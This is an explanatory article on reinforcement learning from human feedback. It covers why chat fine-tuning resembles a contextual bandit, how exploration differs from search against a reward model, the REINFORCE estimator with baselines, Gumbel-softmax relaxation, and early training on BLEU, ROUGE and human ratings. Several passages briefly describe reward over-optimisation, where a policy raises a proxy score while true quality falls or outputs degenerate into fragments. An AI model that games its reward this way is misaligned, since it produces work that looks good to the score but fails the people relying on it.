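# Reward modelling from human feedback without an environment: exploration and non-differentiable labels

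## What reinforcement learning assumes and language-model fine-tuning lacks

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, something outside it reacts, and a number called the reward measures how well the action turned out. Over many attempts, the program shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model then trains on the second model's scores.

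The word "reinforcement" fits language-model fine-tuning only loosely. When a chess program moves a piece, its opponent responds with another move. A chat model in training writes an answer, gets a score from another neural network, and goes on to an unrelated prompt. This raises the question of how the model can find better answers when nothing in the world responds to it. A more technical question is how to use a human opinion, for which nobody has a formula, to adjust billions of parameters.

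### A thermostat and a chatbot

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The room temperature is the *state*, and switching the heater on or off is the *action*. The *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The *environment* is everything outside the learner that reacts to its actions: the heater, the air, the walls, the weather. After each action, the environment moves to a new state according to a *transition rule* and returns a *reward*, which might be one point for every minute the room stays within a degree of the target. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a day. An untrained policy switches the heater on and off at random. After enough episodes, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

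At the start, the learner doesn't know how fast the room warms up. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this lack of knowledge to distinguish reinforcement learning from the classical theory of Markov decision processes (the standard mathematical description of states, actions, transitions and rewards). The classical theory assumes full knowledge of the environment's rules, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to discover them by acting. Actions also have lasting effects. If the learner heats the room too long at noon, the room is still stuffy at one, so a good policy has to account for later rewards as well as the next one.

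Now put a chat model in the thermostat's place and give it the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, match the parts of a decision process to the parts of text generation, and the two tasks line up like this:

| | Thermostat | Chat model in preference fine-tuning |
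|---|---|---|
| Policy | Rule for the heater, random at first | The language model, already fluent |
| State | Room temperature | The prompt plus the tokens so far |
| Action | Heater on or off | The next token, or the whole response |
| Transition | Physics of the room, unknown to the learner | Append the token to the text |
| Reward | Closeness to 70°F, minute by minute | One score from a reward model, at the end |
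| Episode | A day of decisions that affect one another | One prompt and one response |
| What follows | The temperature that the last action left behind | A fresh prompt from a list |

The transition row is unusual because the chat model's rule is trivial and known in advance. The next state is the text so far with the chosen token added to the end. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the task as a "reward-free" Markov decision process whose dynamics are deterministic, known and tree-shaped. The lack of a reward matters as much as the known dynamics, because nothing in the rule for adding tokens makes one explanation of the sky better than another. No instrument can settle whether a ten-year-old would follow the explanation in the way a thermometer can settle whether the room is at 70°F.

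Fine-tuning therefore lacks both a reward and a reaction from the world. The child does not frown or ask what a wavelength is. This also weakens a common argument for learning by interaction, which is that the learner practises recovering from its own mistakes, as a thermostat does after overheating a room. Swamy and colleagues point out that this benefit does not obviously carry over to a language model without a way to backtrack. The model can write a correction later, but it cannot remove the bad sentence.

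### Supplying the missing reward

Developers fill the gap with collected human judgments, usually in three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-3. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example answers that contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give any prompt and response a single numerical score. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm raised the probability of the answers that scored well. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities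 move away from those of a frozen earlier copy (the reference model), kept the policy near its starting point. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training, and several developers train around ten specialist models and distil them into one.

The 31,000 prompts of the last stage carried no human labels. During that stage no person told the model anything. Yet the procedure worked: labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. (That gain comes from all three stages together, so it does not measure what reinforcement learning added.)

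Ouyang and colleagues describe their setup as a "bandit environment" that presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, hold that RLHF lacks an environment in the canonical form. The disagreement is mostly about the word. Formally, anything outside the learner's control that returns rewards is an environment, so a frozen reward model qualifies. However, its makers can't discover new facts about the world by querying it. Their queries reveal something about the reward model itself, which is a compressed record of judgments that people made earlier about other answers. Turning on a heater, by contrast, reveals something about the room, possibly something its builder never knew.

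### One prompt, one pull of the lever

"Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler repeatedly picks one of several machines, pulls its arm and sees the payout, and no pull changes the machines. In a *contextual* bandit, the gambler also gets a clue before each pull, such as a coloured light. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) defines the contextual bandit as a Markov decision process that lasts a single step, in which the action does not affect the next state. For the chat model, the prompt is the clue, the response is the arm and the score is the payout. The next prompt comes from a list and does not depend on the model's response.

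This holds if the whole response counts as one action. *CPGD* (2025) notes that researchers widely use two descriptions, one in which each token is an action and one in which the full response is. In the token-level description, the chat model makes hundreds of decisions in a row and looks much more like the thermostat. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this likeness is superficial, because each state is just the prompt plus the tokens so far, appending a token involves no chance, and the reward arrives only when the text is complete. Writing the tokens therefore assembles a single arm.

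Their paper covers problems with automatically checkable answers, not human preferences. But this step of the argument doesn't depend on where the final reward comes from, so it applies equally to a reward model's score. They also conclude that the training amounts to filtering the model's own outputs and fine-tuning on the result. That derivation relies on rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong, so it applies less directly to a graded score.

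This one-step problem is hard because it has so many arms, one for each possible response. *REBEL* (2024) observes that the number grows exponentially with response length. Chaudhari and colleagues give the vocabulary of the Llama models as 32,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens. No training run can try more than a tiny fraction of them, so learning depends on which responses the policy already tends to write and on how well lessons from one response carry over to others. The single score also does not show which sentence of a long answer was bad.

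Before RLHF was used to train chatbots, researchers who tuned machine-translation systems on sparse user ratings treated a whole translated sentence as one action. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) finds no marked algorithmic difference between their procedure and RLHF.

One advantage of the bandit form is that the training program can return to the same prompt repeatedly, draw sixteen answers and compare their scores. The thermostat can't compare actions this way because it can't return to the same cold morning.

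Real conversations continue after the first answer, but Chaudhari and colleagues limit their analysis to a single turn for simplicity. Lambert notes that developers can model several turns as one longer episode, but then the transition rule is no longer trivial, because the next state depends on what the user types, which no one can specify in advance. The best reply to the question about the sky might be to ask what the child already knows about light. Most of the value of that reply lies in the user's next message, which single-turn training leaves out. Old transcripts help only partly, because the user's second message responds to what an earlier model wrote. To train on reactions to the current model's replies, developers need live users, simulated users, or tasks in which software responds, such as coding with a test suite.

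### Two activities called exploration

A learner explores when it tries something other than its current best guess. If the thermostat leaves the heater off at 66°F, it may find a better action, and either way it measures how fast the room cools. In preference fine-tuning, finding better actions and gathering information are separate tasks, but the literature calls both "exploration".

*Search against the reward model* means sampling responses to find ones that a fixed reward model scores highly. It needs computing power but no people. *Exploration for information* means choosing responses for people to judge based on how much their judgments would improve the reward model. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) uses "exploration" in this second sense and studies how to collect new preference data adaptively to improve both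 the reward model and the policy.

Only exploration for information can yield new facts about human preferences. Suppose the labellers never saw an explanation of the sky with a joke in it. The reward model will still score such an explanation by extrapolating from its training data. The policy could write ten thousand of them and have each one scored, but this would provide no new evidence about whether people like jokes in explanations. A labeller's judgement of even one would provide some. Swamy and colleagues use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to make the general point that passing data through a reward model can only lose information about the data's source, and sampling from the policy cannot create any.

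Search is still useful. A chess problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but finding the mate can take an evening. Similarly, a reward model may already rate a certain kind of answer highly while the policy almost never writes it, and search helps the policy find such answers. Swamy and colleagues ask why the two-stage procedure tends to beat training directly on the comparisons, even though it can only lose information. The explanation they favour is that a model that judges answers well is often simpler to learn than one that writes them well.

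In practice, search and gathering new facts can alternate. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a loop that fits the reward model to the comparisons so far, updates the policy to score well on it, then samples pairs of responses from the new policy for people to label. The policy update is the search, and new facts enter only through the labels. Ouyang and colleagues described the same possibility, though most of their comparisons came from models fine-tuned only with supervised learning.

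Even with fresh labels every round, people label only responses that the policy writes. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, it will appear in about one of every 62,500 batches of sixteen samples, so the labellers will very probably never see it. *General Exploratory Bonus* calls this passive exploration. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. Combined with continual updates to both the reward model and the policy, this matched conventional training on 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, stood in for the human labellers. The result is therefore good evidence that choosing comparisons well saves labels, but weaker evidence about how many it would save with human labellers, who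 may be less consistent.

Search can also help pick the questions. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a policy that raises the score of a fixed reward model also finds the responses on which that model does badly. The conditions include over-optimisation, the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Those responses are good candidates for correction, but someone or something with better knowledge of human preferences still has to supply it.

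### Where the gradient stops

A neural network's output depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in a large language model. To improve the network, a training program calculates whether a tiny increase in each parameter would raise or lower the final score, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the *gradient*, and the procedure that computes it is *backpropagation*. It treats the calculation as a chain of simple operations and works backwards from the score, multiplying slopes link by link until it reaches every parameter. This takes little enough computation to repeat millions of times, but every link in the chain must have a slope that a computer can calculate.

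Supervised fine-tuning meets that condition. The contractor's example specifies the next token, and the probability the network gives that token varies smoothly with the parameters. In preference fine-tuning, the chain would have to run from the parameters to the token probabilities, then to the text the model writes, and then to a person's opinion of that text, but it breaks at the last two steps.

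One break is at the person. A labeller reads two explanations of the sky and clicks on the better one. No formula connects the words to the click, so there is nothing to differentiate. Nor can a developer measure the slope by experiment, because text does not come in tiny increments: the smallest possible edit swaps one token for another, and the click then either stays where it was or flips. The reward model repairs this break. It converts tokens into lists of numbers and those lists into a score, all through smooth operations, so its score does have a slope with respect to the numbers inside it. (The clicks cause no trouble when developers fit the reward model itself, since there they serve as fixed targets, much like the contractors' example answers.)

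The other break is the sampling gap, where the computer draws a token from the policy's probabilities. Suppose the policy gives "light" a probability of 0.60 as the next token and "air" 0.40. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "light" if the number is below 0.60, and "air" otherwise. If it draws 0.30, raising the probability of "light" to 0.6001 doesn't change the token, so the slope is zero. If it draws 0.60005, the same increase changes the token from "air" to "light", a sudden jump that also has no usable slope. A 100-token response takes 100 such draws, each of which affects the ones after it.

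Replacing the labeller with a reward model doesn't remove the sampling gap. The usual way around it is the score-function estimator, which estimates the gradient using the reward's value and doesn't need its slope. This works because the probability of the sampled text changes smoothly with the parameters, even though the text itself does not. The algorithm behind InstructGPT belongs to this family, and Asghari and colleagues still used a variant of it in 2026. Standard preference fine-tuning thus trains a reward model whose score has a slope, but doesn't use that slope to train the policy.

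## Up to 2016: gradients for scores that cannot be differentiated

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived the score-function estimator for small neural networks whose units chose their outputs at random. The network produced an output and received one number from its environment, and every unit had to adjust its weights using only that number as feedback. A language model that writes a response and gets a single score has the same problem, and the same derivation solves it.

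### Deriving the estimator

Take one prompt and a policy with a single adjustable parameter, θ. Let p(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and r(y) the reward for that response. Because the policy picks responses at random, training aims to raise the expected reward J, which is the average reward weighted by probability. The sum runs over all possible responses:

J = Σ p(y) · r(y)

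Training needs the slope of J with respect to θ. Changing θ changes how often the policy writes each response, but it doesn't change what a given response is worth. A labeller who likes a certain explanation of the sky likes it just as much if the policy rarely writes it. So r(y) behaves as a constant:

dJ/dθ = Σ r(y) · dp(y)/dθ

The reward in this line doesn't have to be differentiable, because the derivative applies only to the probability. The reward is just a number, so it could come from a formula, a click or the roll of a die.

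The line is no use for computing anything, though. It has one term for every possible response, and there are about 10^450 of those at 100 tokens. Sampling doesn't help yet either, because, as Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) note in *The Concrete Distribution*, the sum does not have the form of an average. The terms would need to carry the weight p(y), and they don't. A rule from calculus puts it there. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so dp/dθ equals p · d(log p)/dθ. Substituting this gives:

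dJ/dθ = Σ p(y) · r(y) · d(log p(y))/dθ

This is an average over the responses that the policy itself writes. The training program can draw one response, look up its reward, and multiply the reward by the slope of the response's log-probability. Any single result may be far off, but the results are right on average, which makes the estimator *unbiased*. (Statisticians call the slope of the log-probability the "score function", which is where the name comes from. It has nothing to do with a reward model's score.)

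For text, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Backpropagation computes the gradient of each token's log-probability, and the method multiplies all of these gradients by the same reward. Williams also covered this case, with one reward at the end of a series of steps, and found learning especially slow because the method spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the network did.

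Williams named the family of algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset is the baseline, and the eligibility is the slope of the log-probability.

### Two responses, worked through

Suppose the policy can write only two responses, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. B's probability is the sigmoid of θ, 1/(1 + e^−θ), which turns any number into a probability. A earns a reward of 0 and B earns a reward of 1.

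The expected reward is then B's probability, p = 0.2. The slope of a sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the exact gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The log-probability of B has slope 1 − p = 0.8, and that of A has slope −p = −0.2. When the policy writes B, the estimate is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. When it writes A, the estimate is 0 × (−0.2) = 0. The average estimate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which equals the exact gradient, although no single draw does. The variance, the average squared distance from 0.16, is 0.1024.

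| Rewards for A and B | Baseline | Estimate if the policy writes A | Estimate if it writes B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | none | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.1024 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |
| 10 and 11 | none | −2 | 8.8 | 0.16 | 18.66 |
| 10 and 11 | 10.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |

The second row subtracts a baseline of 0.2, the average reward, before multiplying. The average of the products stays at 0.16, and the variance falls by almost half. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) proves that a baseline b never shifts the average. Its total contribution is b times the sum of the slopes of all the probabilities. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0. The proof requires only that b does not depend on the response the policy drew.

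Adding 10 to both rewards does not change which response is better, but without a baseline it raises the variance to about 18.7. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true gradient would take 400 samples in the first row, 225 in the second and 72,900 in the third. This matters in practice because reward model scores have no natural zero.

In the third row, most updates also move the policy towards the worse output, A. Four draws in five produce A, and each makes A more likely because its reward is positive. Only the rarer, larger updates from draws of B correct this. Williams describes the result as a biased random walk, which has some chance of settling permanently on A. With a baseline between the two rewards, draws of either output move the policy towards B.

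Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, derive the baseline with the lowest variance for a unit with two outputs, like this one. It improves on the average reward by weighting each reward in the average by the square of its log-probability slope. Here it equals 0.8, and both draws then give exactly 0.16, with no noise. The noise cancels completely only because there are just two responses. Williams reported that early simulations with the minimum-variance baseline learned only slightly faster than with the mean, and that it was harder to estimate.

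### Differentiating through the draw

The score-function estimator compares the rewards of different samples to estimate which direction increases the reward. If the reward is differentiable, its gradient at a single sample can show that direction, and the pathwise estimator uses this gradient.

For example, a controller might set a room's temperature directly by drawing a temperature y from a bell curve with mean μ = 68 and standard deviation 1, with a reward of −(y − 70)². The draw can be rewritten as y = μ + z, where z is noise from a bell curve centred on zero and doesn't depend on μ. For a given z, raising μ raises y by the same amount, so the pathwise estimate of the gradient is the slope of the reward at y, −2(y − 70). It averages 4, the correct gradient, with a variance of 4. The score-function estimator also averages 4, but its variance is 87, or 42 with the average reward as a baseline.

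Williams described this method in 1992 as backpropagating through a random number generator. Maddison and colleagues report that three groups independently introduced it in 2013 and 2014 to train models with hidden random variables, and that it became known as the reparameterization trick. They call it the usual choice wherever it applies.

Pathwise gradients don't apply directly to text. They need a differentiable reward and a sample that changes smoothly with the parameters, and the sampling gap means that text samples don't change smoothly. In the two-response example, the true gradient is 0.16, but the pathwise estimate is 0 on practically every draw, so averaging more draws doesn't help. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about pathwise gradients for discrete choices in general.

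### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

In November 2016, two groups independently published a way to replace a categorical draw with a smooth approximation. Maddison and colleagues called it the Concrete distribution. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, called it Gumbel-Softmax, which became the more common name.

It starts from the Gumbel-max trick, an older method of exact sampling. For each token i, which has probability π_i, the computer draws a uniform random number u_i between 0 and 1 and computes the noise g_i = −log(−log u_i). It adds this noise to log π_i and picks the token with the largest total. This picks each token i with probability exactly π_i. As with the bell curve, the randomness comes from outside the parameters. But picking the largest total is still an all-or-nothing step, so its slope is zero or undefined.

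The relaxation replaces that step with a softmax, which converts the totals into weights that add up to 1:

y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

The number τ is the temperature. Suppose A and B again have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.1 for A and 1.0 for B. A has the larger total of log-probability and noise, so exact sampling would return A. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives A a weight of 0.99, which is close to choosing A outright. At 1 the weight is 0.62, and at 10 it is 0.51, almost an even mixture. The network then uses these weights to average the lists of numbers that stand for A and B, and processes the result as if it were a token, so every step has a slope.

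Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the temperature: lowering it brings samples closer to discrete choices but makes the gradients noisier. They usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, without reaching zero. Gourevitch and colleagues add that gradients can vanish at very low temperatures, which brings back the original problem.

Relaxation biases the gradient. A relaxed gradient is correct for the average reward of mixtures of tokens, but a deployed model writes real tokens. Nobody can judge how good a response is if its third word is 62% "light" and 38% "air".

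In a variant called *straight-through* estimation, the network draws a real token rather than a mixture and computes the reward from it. The backward pass then replaces the hard choice with a smooth function. Bengio and colleagues credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In its original form, the backward pass treats the choice as if it had copied its input. The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax instead uses the slope of the softmax mixture.

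This means the forward pass scores a real response, but the gradient is still biased, as the two-response example shows. Let b be 1 for response B and 0 for A. The reward could be b or b². Both give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, so the true gradient is 0.16 either way. One common form of the straight-through estimator multiplies the slope of the reward at the sampled response by p(1 − p). For b, the slope is always 1, so the estimate is exactly 0.16 on every draw. For b², the slope is 0 at A and 2 at B, and the estimate averages only 0.064. The estimate therefore depends on the reward function's values between real responses, where there are no human judgments to determine which function is right.

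A biased gradient with little noise can still train a network better than an unbiased one with a lot. Jang and colleagues tested this by having networks fill in the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half, making twenty ten-way random choices in each of two layers. The error was 73.1 with the score-function estimator, 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax and 59.7 with its straight-through variant. However, they compared only single-sample methods. Maddison and colleagues compared the Gumbel-softmax relaxation with a score-function method that draws several samples and computes a baseline for each from the others, and neither was consistently better. Much of the relaxation's advantage over the score-function estimator may therefore have come from the estimator's poor baselines. *MuProp* (2015) likewise reports that an unbiased estimator with a better baseline clearly beat straight-through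 estimation on some tasks.

Ten-way choices are also a long way from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words.

### Training text generators on BLEU and ROUGE

Before anyone trained a reward model for chatbots, researchers building translation and summarisation systems had another kind of reward, the overlap between a system's output and a text that a person had written. BLEU, the usual measure for translation, counts how many of the output's one- to four-word sequences also appear in the human version, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE-2, used for summaries, measures how many of the human version's two-word sequences appear in the output. A program can compute both scores instantly, but neither can be differentiated, because the counts jump when a word changes.

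So researchers trained their systems to predict the next word of the human text instead. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified two faults in this approach. Training rewarded one word at a time, while the test scored whole sentences. Also, the system always continued human text in training, but in use it had to continue its own output, including any errors. They called this second fault *exposure bias*.

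The score-function estimator addresses both, since the system writes its own sentence and receives the BLEU or ROUGE score as a reward. Ranzato and colleagues point out that the calculation differs little from supervised training. The target at each position is the word the system drew instead of the human's word, and REINFORCE scales the update by the reward minus the baseline. The update makes the drawn word more likely if this difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

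The MIXER algorithm began with ordinary supervised training. It then used REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each sentence and kept supervised training for the rest. Over time, the REINFORCE portion grew backwards until it covered the whole sentence. A small linear model predicted the reward from the network's internal state, and MIXER used this prediction as the baseline.

"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" compared MIXER with three alternatives. The first was plain supervised training. The second, Data as Demonstrator, sometimes fed the system its own earlier words but still trained it to predict the next word in the human-written text. The third fed the system a weighted mixture of its most probable words, which let gradients pass through the inputs.

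| Training method | Headline writing (ROUGE-2) | German–English translation (BLEU) | Image captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.80 |
| Data as Demonstrator | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
| Mixture of likely words | 12.78 | 17.77 | 26.42 |
| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on all three tasks, but seemingly for different reasons. In translation, Data as Demonstrator achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain over plain supervised training without using BLEU as a reward, so training on the model's own outputs probably mattered most. In headline writing, Data as Demonstrator did worse than supervised training, and the whole gain appeared only when ROUGE was the reward.

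The poor results for mixtures of words are only weak evidence against differentiable relaxations, because that method smoothed the inputs but still trained on next-word prediction rather than the sentence-level score.

Rennie and colleagues followed with self-critical sequence training, which they applied to image captions. They used CIDEr, another measure of overlap with human captions, as the reward and changed the baseline. The system writes one caption by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word, as it would in use. The second caption's reward is the baseline for the first, so a sampled caption becomes more likely only if it scores higher than what the system would normally have written. The method needs no extra network to predict rewards.

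With the same caption model throughout, supervised training scored 90.9 on CIDEr, MIXER without a baseline 101.9, MIXER with its learned baseline 104.9, and self-critical training 106.3. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the metric, and a smaller part from the baselines. Self-critical training also raised the best score on the task's public leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. But that comparison includes a different caption model and the combined output of four networks, so the 15-point gain from 90.9 to 106.3 better measures the training method's effect.

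These gains are on the metric used for training, and other metrics didn't always improve. When Rennie and colleagues trained on METEOR, another overlap measure, METEOR rose from 24.1 to 25.9 while CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5. Ranzato and colleagues saw the same with headlines, where training on ROUGE lowered BLEU to 5.80, compared with 8.16 for plain supervised training. Training on CIDEr raised all four captioning measures, though only after Rennie and colleagues counted the end-of-sentence marker as a word. Leaving it out produced trivial fragments such as "with a".

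Word overlap also does not measure factual accuracy. One article reported a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures, but MIXER's headline stated that "greece does not take radical measures".

### Why training could not start from scratch

Ranzato and colleagues also tried REINFORCE on a network with random initial weights. They never got it to converge in a reasonable time and left it out of their results.

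The two-response example explains the failure. When the policy wrote A, the reward and the gradient estimate were both 0, so the policy learned only from B, which it wrote one time in five. Now suppose the network picks words at random from a vocabulary of 10,000. ROUGE-2 is zero unless the output contains a pair of neighbouring words from the human headline, and the chance of producing any particular pair is one in 100 million. Nearly every sample gets zero reward. A baseline doesn't help, because the average reward is nearly zero too. Even the exact gradient would be of little use, because in the example it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of B. If p is one in 100 million, the gradient is about that small too.

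Supervised training improves these odds. Ranzato and colleagues measure its effect by *perplexity*, roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step. Perplexity is near 10,000 for a random network and about 50 for a good model trained on one of their datasets. By that rough measure, training raises the chance of hitting a particular pair of words from one in 100 million to one in 2,500. A program that samples thousands of sentences will then see such rewards regularly and can start to learn from the differences between them.

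This is a matter of coverage, since the estimator can only reinforce what the starting model already writes occasionally. Too much supervised training also limits exploration, because a confident model samples less varied sentences. Rennie and colleagues stopped the supervised stage early for one group of caption models so that these would explore more at the start of reinforcement learning. They also found that captioning did not need MIXER's gradual schedule, and that they could switch to REINFORCE for the whole sentence as soon as the supervised stage ended.

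### Which of these tools are still in use

The score-function estimator remains the standard way to train a language model on a reward in 2026. In *NeuroMAS*, for example, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a network of language models that pass written messages to one another and receive one reward for the final answer. They use REINFORCE with a baseline because the gradient can't pass through sampled words, the same reason Ranzato and colleagues gave in 2015. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) still give variance as the main drawback, since the estimator ignores the slope of the reward even when there is one.

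Baselines are also still used, in a simpler form. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the reward of an extra, most-probable caption with the average reward of the other samples, a baseline from earlier work, and got better captions without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) used the average reward of all the samples for an image. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for language models, does much the same with a group of responses to one prompt.

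The supervised warm start, once a preliminary step, is now most of the training. A chat model trains on a large part of the internet and learns to imitate thousands of example answers before it receives any reward. MIXER's word-by-word schedule did not become standard.

Researchers still use Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimation, mostly outside the standard recipe for preference fine-tuning. Gourevitch and colleagues propose a successor that replaces the Gumbel noise with the step-by-step denoising used in image generators. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies straight-through Gumbel-softmax to simulations in which the next reaction is a random choice. The forward pass simulates each reaction exactly, and the gradients, though biased, were good enough to fit the model.

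## 2016 to 2019: human judgments become a learned reward

BLEU and ROUGE measure how much a sentence overlaps with a human-written reference text. A bilingual reader can judge a translation without one, and will notice serious mistakes that barely change the overlap. But readers are slow and may rate the same sentence differently a week later, while a program can compute BLEU millions of times in one training run. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers tried training on human judgments directly, then moved to training a second network to predict them.

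### Translation systems that learned from ratings

In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) trained a system that produced one translation per sentence and received a score for it, but was never shown a correct translation. A program simulated human users by computing each score as BLEU against a reference translation. Translation quality improved, with results comparable to those of methods that receive richer feedback.

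Later that year, *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) analysed the method, again the score-function estimator, as a form of gradient descent. It also studied a version that samples two outputs and learns only from which one is better. This version converged fastest on both tasks (translation and finding the noun phrases in a sentence), and its gradient estimates had the lowest variance. So by 2016 a model could learn from comparisons without a reward model, although a program still supplied the comparisons.

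Human raters are less consistent than BLEU. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested how much inconsistency the training could tolerate. They examined 7,200 sentences that several people had each rated, and found that a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from a single rater. They then distorted BLEU scores to imitate human ratings, by rounding them to a few levels, adding noise and skewing them as a habitually harsh rater might. At realistic levels of distortion, their neural translation system did not learn significantly worse than from clean scores. This is probably because rating errors that average to zero make the gradient estimate noisier but leave its average unchanged.

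Ratings from real customers were harder to learn from. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to Spanish translations of about 69,000 product titles. The ratings did not correlate with those of three bilingual annotators, who also agreed little with one another. Training on the stars gave a BLEU score of 28.19, the same as training on randomised stars and slightly below the original system's 28.38. A customer who gives one star may dislike the product, the photograph or the whole transaction, and if the stars carry almost no information about the translation, collecting more of them won't help much.

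The eBay system did improve, to 31.98, when it was trained to imitate the logged translations without using the star ratings. It had never seen product titles before, so the gain came from exposure to that kind of text. Search behaviour proved more useful than stars, since customers have a reason to click on the right product but no particular reason to rate a translation carefully. When a customer typed a Spanish query and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded words in the title that matched the query. This raised the measured match between titles and queries from 46 to 68, compared with 63 for imitation combined with a sentence-level reward. BLEU hardly differed between those two methods.

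### Fitting an estimator to 800 translations

The same group's other 2018 study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler), collected ratings under better conditions. University students fluent in German and English judged 800 translations of TED talks. Sixteen rated single translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared pairs. Agreement was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for each student's personal use of the scale raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. Contrary to a common assumption, comparisons were no more reliable than ratings.

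The researchers then trained a translation system in two ways. The first used the 800 ratings directly, so the system could learn only from those 800 translations. The second used the ratings to fit a *reward estimator*, a small network that predicts the rating of any translation. The translation system then sampled new translations and learned from their predicted ratings.

| Reward used for training | BLEU on TED talks |
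|---|---|
| None (original system) | 27.0 |
| Human ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Estimator fitted to human comparisons | 27.8 |
| Estimator fitted to human five-point ratings | 28.1 |
| Estimator fitted to simulated ratings of the same translations | 28.2 |
| Simulated rating for every new sample | 32.5 |

Human noise cost very little here, since estimators fitted to human and simulated ratings differed by only 0.1 BLEU. The shortage of ratings mattered far more. With an accurate score for every sample, the system gained 5.5 points. (That row also benefits from a simulated rating that closely resembles BLEU, the test measure.)

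The estimator's 0.6-point advantage over direct training is harder to interpret, because it does not come from better use of the 800 ratings alone. To stop the estimator from overfitting, Kreutzer and colleagues also trained it on 90,000 general-domain translations with computed overlap scores, which direct training did not use. The estimator could score any translation, but the researchers didn't trust it on translations unlike those it had seen, so they limited exploration by making the system sample conservatively.

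### Agents with a simulator and no reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied a learned reward to video games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the reward model's scores. Both trained at the same time, so people kept seeing clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

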